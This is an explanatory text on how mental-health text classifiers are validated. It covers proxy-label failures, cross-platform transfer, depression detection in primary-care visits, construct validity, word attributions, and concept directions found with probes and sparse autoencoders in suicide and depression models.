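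An earlier study, *Methodological Gaps in Predicting Mental Health States from Social Media* (Ernala, Birnbaum and colleagues, 2019), tested proxy labels against clinical diagnoses of schizophrenia, not depression. The researchers trained three classifiers on Twitter users with different proxy labels and a fourth on diagnosed patients, then tested all four on 20 other patients and 9 healthy people.

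| Label used for training | AUC, same source | AUC, patient test | Patients found | Healthy people flagged |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Follows a schizophrenia support organisation | 0.95 | 0.20 | 2 of 20 | 5 of 9 |
| Reports a diagnosis | 0.80 | 0.38 | 12 of 20 | 7 of 9 |
| Reports a diagnosis that clinicians judged genuine | 0.85 | 0.51 | 15 of 20 | 8 of 9 |
| Has a clinical diagnosis | 0.76 | 0.82 | 14 of 20 | 1 of 9 |

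The first classifier had the highest score on its own data but did much worse than guessing when tested on patients. An organisation's followers include carers, professionals and charities, who discuss mental health even when they aren't ill. The classifier had learned to associate the words "mental", "health" and "illness" with having schizophrenia, and swearing with not having it. It classified a healthy person who had written about a "mental screenshot of notes" as having schizophrenia, and a patient who swore a lot as healthy.

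With only 29 people in the test, the AUC of 0.38 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.15 to 0.61. The classifiers' training data differed in platform as well as label. The proxy data came from Twitter, but 99% of the posts by patients and healthy participants came from Facebook, which gave the patient-trained classifier an advantage.

Ernala and colleagues argue that language on the two platforms was equivalent, citing a similarity of 0.98 for patients and 0.84 for healthy people. Yet they treat a similarity of 0.907 between the organisation's followers and the patients as evidence of a mismatch. They calculated similarity somewhat differently in the two comparisons, but the figures hardly rule out a platform effect.

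Different labels are an even more likely explanation for a recent failure. Pall and Yadav (2026), in *Cross-Platform Generalisation Failure in Mental Health Natural Language Processing*, trained four transformers to classify posts as normal, depression, anxiety or stress. Average AUC across the classes was at least 0.98 on held-out posts from the same collection, 0.64 to 0.70 on Reddit comments and about 0.60 on tweets. But the new texts had emotion labels that the researchers converted, for example by counting sadness, grief, remorse and disappointment on Reddit as depression. A sound depression classifier should often be scored as wrong against those labels, since people can be sad or disappointed without being depressed.

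Pall and Yadav say the labels can't explain the failure because AUC fell by similar amounts when they grouped the classes in other ways, but every grouping started from the same emotion labels. The texts also differed in length, averaging 118 words in the original collection, 13.5 on Reddit and 19 on Twitter. Further training on 286 to 625 examples from the new platform raised AUC by 0.216 on average, but those examples teach a model what the labels mean there as well as the platform's language.

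A classifier can perform well on other data when the labels match. Moon and colleagues developed DepressLLM on South Koreans' memories, labelled with the PHQ-9, and tested it on the American DAIC-WOZ interviews, labelled with the PHQ-8. At a cutoff of 10, its AUC was 0.880. But the untuned baseline, GPT-4.1, reached 0.875, so the result doesn't show that the training on memories transferred. General-purpose models may already contain most of the knowledge the task requires.

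Some groups may also be harder to classify whatever the training data. Sherman, Harrigian and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Understanding the Role of Gender in Deploying Social Media-Based Mental Health*, trained one classifier on men and another on women, then tested both on both groups. Both scored higher on men. One scored 0.770 on men and 0.702 on women, and the other scored 0.758 and 0.707. Changing the training group barely changed the scores, much as training on Black Facebook users' posts had not helped a classifier predict their depression scores. But the test sets had only about 300 men and 265 women, so chance could explain the gender gap.

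Researchers can separate these explanations by labelling some of the new texts under both definitions. If the classifier does well under the original definition and badly under the new one, the labels are the main problem. If it does badly under both, the cause is more likely to be a shortcut or unfamiliar language. *Measuring Mental Health Variables in Computational Research* (Shani and Stade, 2025) similarly recommends comparing a proxy label with an established clinical measure, even if only for some participants.

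### Depression in routine medical visits

Researchers usually collect text from people who are discussing mental health or who have announced a diagnosis. *Depression Detection at the Point of Care* instead used recordings of 1,108 primary care visits. Patients had come about all sorts of problems, and 253 of them scored 10 or more on the PHQ-9.

| Model | AUC, whole conversation | AUC, patient only | AUC, doctor and staff only |
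|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-OSS 120B, prompted | 0.774 | 0.736 | 0.743 |
| Sentence representations | 0.740 | 0.720 | 0.711 |
| LIWC word categories | 0.742 | 0.557 | 0.534 |

GPT-OSS was the only model not trained on these visits, so its result is the closest to a transfer test. It had an AUC of 0.825 on the E-DAIC interviews, where Ellie asks about distress, although Ishikawa and Duke used a different prompt there. The comparison suggests that the model loses some accuracy in ordinary conversation but remains useful.

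At the cutoff with the highest F1, GPT-OSS found 187 of the 253 depressed patients (74% recall) and raised about 283 false alarms (40% precision). A meta-analysis cited in the study found that family doctors recognise about 50% of depressed patients, with a precision of 42%. The comparison favours the model somewhat, because the researchers chose its cutoff using the same visits they scored it on.

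GPT-OSS identified depression as well from the doctors' and staff's words as from the patients' words. The doctors and staff may have been responding to signs of depression or to something already in the patient's records. Patients also completed the PHQ-9 at the visit, so some recordings may include discussion of it. Like Ellie's follow-up questions, these cues help least when nobody has noticed the depression.

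The LIWC model's much worse performance on patients' speech may reflect a processing error rather than a weakness of word categories. Among patients without depression, positive words reportedly made up 13.2% of their speech but only 2.9% of the whole conversation. Since patients contributed nearly half the words, the two averages can't both be right if they were calculated the same way. The whole-conversation result is more plausible, and in that test LIWC did as well as the sentence representations.

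### Comparing the score with other measures

Even when a classifier passes a transfer test, it can be unclear what its score measures. Researchers examine construct validity, the degree to which a score measures what it is said to measure, by comparing the score with several others.

Convergent validity is agreement with another measure of the same thing. A sound depression classifier's output should correlate clearly with a separately collected PHQ-9 score or clinical rating. Li and colleagues checked this by comparing language models' interview ratings with the PHQ-9. *Responsible Evaluation of AI for Mental Health* (2026) describes a study by Gu and colleagues that set a minimum correlation of 0.50 in advance. In 145 new participants, language-based scores for depression and worry correlated with questionnaires at 0.60 to 0.79.

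Discriminant validity requires a depression score to agree less with measures of other things, such as anxiety or general distress, than with other measures of depression. Gu and colleagues' scores did less well on this test. Their models' depression and worry scores correlated at 0.88 to 0.95 when both came from the same answers, so the two were barely distinguishable.

A sound depression classifier won't necessarily show a large gap between its correlations with depression and PTSD, because the conditions overlap. Among Lin's participants, PHQ-8 scores correlated with PTSD severity at 0.84. Suppose a rater tracks only PHQ-8 scores, with random error, and correlates with them at 0.60. It should then correlate with PTSD severity at about 0.60 × 0.84, or 0.50. Errors in the questionnaires could make that gap of 0.10 disappear. Lin found that only 4% of the 880 raters correlated significantly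 more strongly with the PHQ-8 than with PTSD severity, but cautioned that the overlap prevents firm conclusions about whether the raters can separate the two conditions.

The ratings also reflected something besides depression scores. Among participants below the depression cutoff, those with more PTSD symptoms received more positive ratings than their PHQ-8 scores predicted. So did people who talked more, whatever their PHQ-8 score. The link with talking more appeared in both sets of interviews, with partial correlations of about 0.25. Longer answers may contain more evidence of distress, but a rater could also be responding to the amount of text.

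The questionnaire can share the classifier's weakness. Shani and Stade cite evidence that self-report measures of depression may partly capture anxiety or general distress. A classifier that agrees very closely with one of these questionnaires could therefore have learned to measure the same mixture.

Incremental validity is what a classifier adds to a simpler predictor. To see whether a classifier does more than respond to surface cues, researchers can first predict symptom scores from keyword counts and sentiment, then add the classifier's output. The gain in explained variation is

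ΔR² = R²(keywords + sentiment + classifier) − R²(keywords + sentiment).

Suppose the keyword-and-sentiment baseline and two classifiers each correlate with the PHQ-9 at 0.45, so each explains about 20% of the variation in PHQ-9 scores. If the first classifier correlates with the baseline at 0.90, the two together explain 21%, and ΔR² is only 0.01. If the second correlates with the baseline at 0.30, the two together explain 31%, and ΔR² is 0.11. Both classifiers have the same convergent validity, but the first one's scores nearly duplicate the baseline's.

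A sound classifier should have a clearly positive ΔR² on people who were not in the training data. Researchers need to test it on new people because adding even a worthless predictor can't lower R² on the data used to fit the model. A gain still doesn't prove understanding, because a cue missing from the baseline, such as the topic of a forum, could produce it. Adding post length, topic, age and gender to the baseline makes the test stricter.

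### Which words affected the output

Attribution methods estimate how much each word contributed to a classifier's output. For a linear model, researchers can calculate this from the weights. Ernala and colleagues used the weights to trace the false alarm about the healthy person to words about mental health. Sherman and colleagues used them to find that "my mum" counted towards depression in the classifier trained on men and against it in the one trained on women.

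Transformers combine words in more complicated ways, so attributions for them are approximations. One method measures how quickly the output changes when the numbers representing a word change slightly. Another removes some text and measures how much the output changes. Nguyen and colleagues removed whole posts from the history of one depressed user whom BERT and the symptom model had both classified correctly. The symptom model depended most on posts about low self-esteem and wanting life to end, while BERT depended most on posts about loneliness and life after college. Two models can therefore reach the same correct answer from different evidence, although we can't tell from one user how common this is.

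Pall and Yadav listed the ten words with the highest attributions for each class on each platform. For each of the four transformers, the depression list from its original collection shared no words with the one from Twitter. This is consistent with the models relying on vocabulary specific to one source. But a word can only make the list if it appears in the collection, so two collections about different subjects would produce different lists even for a sound classifier. The method also measures only the size of a word's effect, not whether the word raised or lowered the probability.

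Highlighting a word also doesn't show how the model used it. "Sleep" could matter because the model detected a report of insomnia or because the word was common in depressed users' posts. Testing the model on altered sentences can distinguish between these possibilities.

### Topics inside a suicide classifier

Researchers use concept-based probes to look for something broader than a word, such as family conflict or hopelessness. Each layer of a transformer turns a text into a long list of numbers called activations, which researchers can treat as a point in a high-dimensional space. They collect texts with and without the concept and find the direction that best separates the two sets of points. If texts about family conflict lie consistently further along that direction, the activations contain information about family conflict.

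Ghanadian, Nejadgholi and Al Osman (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy: Interpreting Topic Representation in Suicide Ideation Detection Models*, examined how two versions of ALBERT, a small transformer, represent topics. They worried that a classifier could rely too much on common topics and respond too little to rare ones. They trained one version on data from Reddit users labelled for suicide risk, and the other on some of those data plus machine-written posts about topics that were rare in the original, such as immigration.

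The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each set of 768 activations as a combination of a few features from a list of 4,096. For each topic, they measured the cosine distance between the average features of posts about it and those of unrelated Reddit posts. A distance of 0 means the two averages point in the same direction.

| Topic | Original training | With machine-written posts |
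|---|---:|---:|
| Relationship problems | 0.178 | 0.513 |
| Family issues | 0.199 | 0.466 |
| Racism | 0.024 | 0.239 |
| Immigration | 0.015 | 0.199 |
| Hopelessness | 0.217 | 0.200 |
| Unemployment | 0.903 | 0.824 |

The distance increased for 11 of the 13 topics in the published table, and the researchers conclude that the additional posts gave the model clearer representations of the topics. But the test can't isolate the effect of topic, because the posts about each topic were machine-written and related to suicide, whereas the comparison posts were written by Reddit users about other things. The second model had trained on machine-written posts, so it may have become better at recognising their style. A more informative test would compare machine-written suicidal posts about immigration with similar posts about other topics.

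A clear representation of immigration might help the model recognise suicidal thoughts in posts about immigration, or it might lead the model to treat immigration itself as a warning sign. The researchers acknowledge that cosine distance doesn't establish whether a topic affects the predictions.

### Symptom directions in a language model

In *Interpretable Symptom Vectors for Depression in a Large Language Model*, Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) looked for a representation of depression in Gemma-3-27B, a general-purpose model they had not trained to detect it. They took 51 symptom descriptions from clinical sources such as DSM-5 and the PHQ-9 and averaged the model's activations separately for mood, physical symptoms and suicidality. They then took the average of these three groups and subtracted the average for nine positive excerpts from sources including Tolstoy and the US Constitution,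 which gave them a "depression vector". A text's depression score was the cosine similarity between its activations and this vector.

The scores perfectly separated the 51 clinical descriptions from the nine positive excerpts (AUC 1.000), but the researchers had built the vector from those same texts. With 5,376 averaged activations per text and only 60 texts, some direction would almost certainly separate any two groups, even randomly chosen ones. The researchers treat the perfect score only as a consistency check.

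The AUC fell to 0.789 on new texts, which were 423 excerpts about depression and 423 descriptions of happy moments. The two groups' scores overlapped so much that Zhu and colleagues say the method can't reliably classify individual excerpts. The "depressive" texts included 172 passages from a handbook, among them a statement that people with depression show "biased processing of emotional material". The score can therefore partly separate writing about depression from happy writing. The test can't show whether the score separates depression from negative tone, because it included no sad texts by people without depression.

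The symptom directions have a similar limitation. The table shows the median score of new excerpts on each direction, after a correction for the overlap between directions:

| Excerpts about | Mood direction | Physical direction | Suicidality direction |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Mood | −0.08 | 0.22 | 0.85 |
| Physical symptoms | −0.64 | 0.74 | 0.91 |
| Suicidality | −0.74 | 0.34 | 1.40 |

In each column, the matching excerpts have the highest median, which the researchers present as evidence that the directions generalise. In each row, however, suicidality has the highest median. Someone who treated a text's highest-scoring symptom as its main one would label the typical excerpt of all three kinds as suicidal. The scores can help rank texts on one symptom, but they don't give a usable symptom profile of a single text.

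The activations in the pilot experiment also reflected a surface cue, with descriptions from one source standing apart from all the others because they were bullet-point lists. The team had Claude Opus 4 rewrite every text as third-person prose to remove such differences. This made the comparison fairer but also removed the first-person pronouns and individual phrasing that a classifier would encounter in practice.

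### Why finding a concept isn't enough

A model can contain information that its output doesn't use. Suppose a classifier has two internal numbers. The first is 1 if the text contains the word "depressed", and the second is 1 if the writer reports insomnia. The final step uses only the first number to calculate the probability of depression, which is 88% with the word and 12% without it. A probe can detect insomnia perfectly from the second number, but changing that number doesn't change the probability.

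The same can happen with directions. Let **a** be a model's activations, **v** a concept's direction and **w** the weights that turn activations into an output score. Moving the activations a distance c along the concept's direction changes the score by

**w** · (**a** + c**v**) − **w** · **a** = c(**w** · **v**).

If **w** and **v** are perpendicular, the change is zero, no matter how accurately a probe can find the concept. In a deep network, later layers can transform the activations before they affect the output, so researchers have to make the change and run the rest of the model. A method called TCAV estimates the effect of a very small change along the direction. Ghanadian and colleagues propose a more direct experiment for future work: switching off or amplifying individual features and measuring the effect on predictions.

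Gemma was not producing a depression label in Zhu and colleagues' study, so they would have had to add a classifier to test dependence on depression symptoms in this way. Their directions show what someone could extract from the model's activations. A chatbot or screening tool built on the same model might use those directions differently or not at all.

Moving a model's activations along a direction can also give a misleading result. If most writers who report insomnia also use the word "depressed", a probe for insomnia may find a direction that mixes the two. Moving the activations along that direction would change the output, and a researcher could wrongly attribute the change to insomnia. To prevent this, researchers can train the probe on examples that cross insomnia with the word, like the set for the keyword and distress. They can also move the activations the same distance in random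 directions as a control, because any large enough disturbance can change a model's output.
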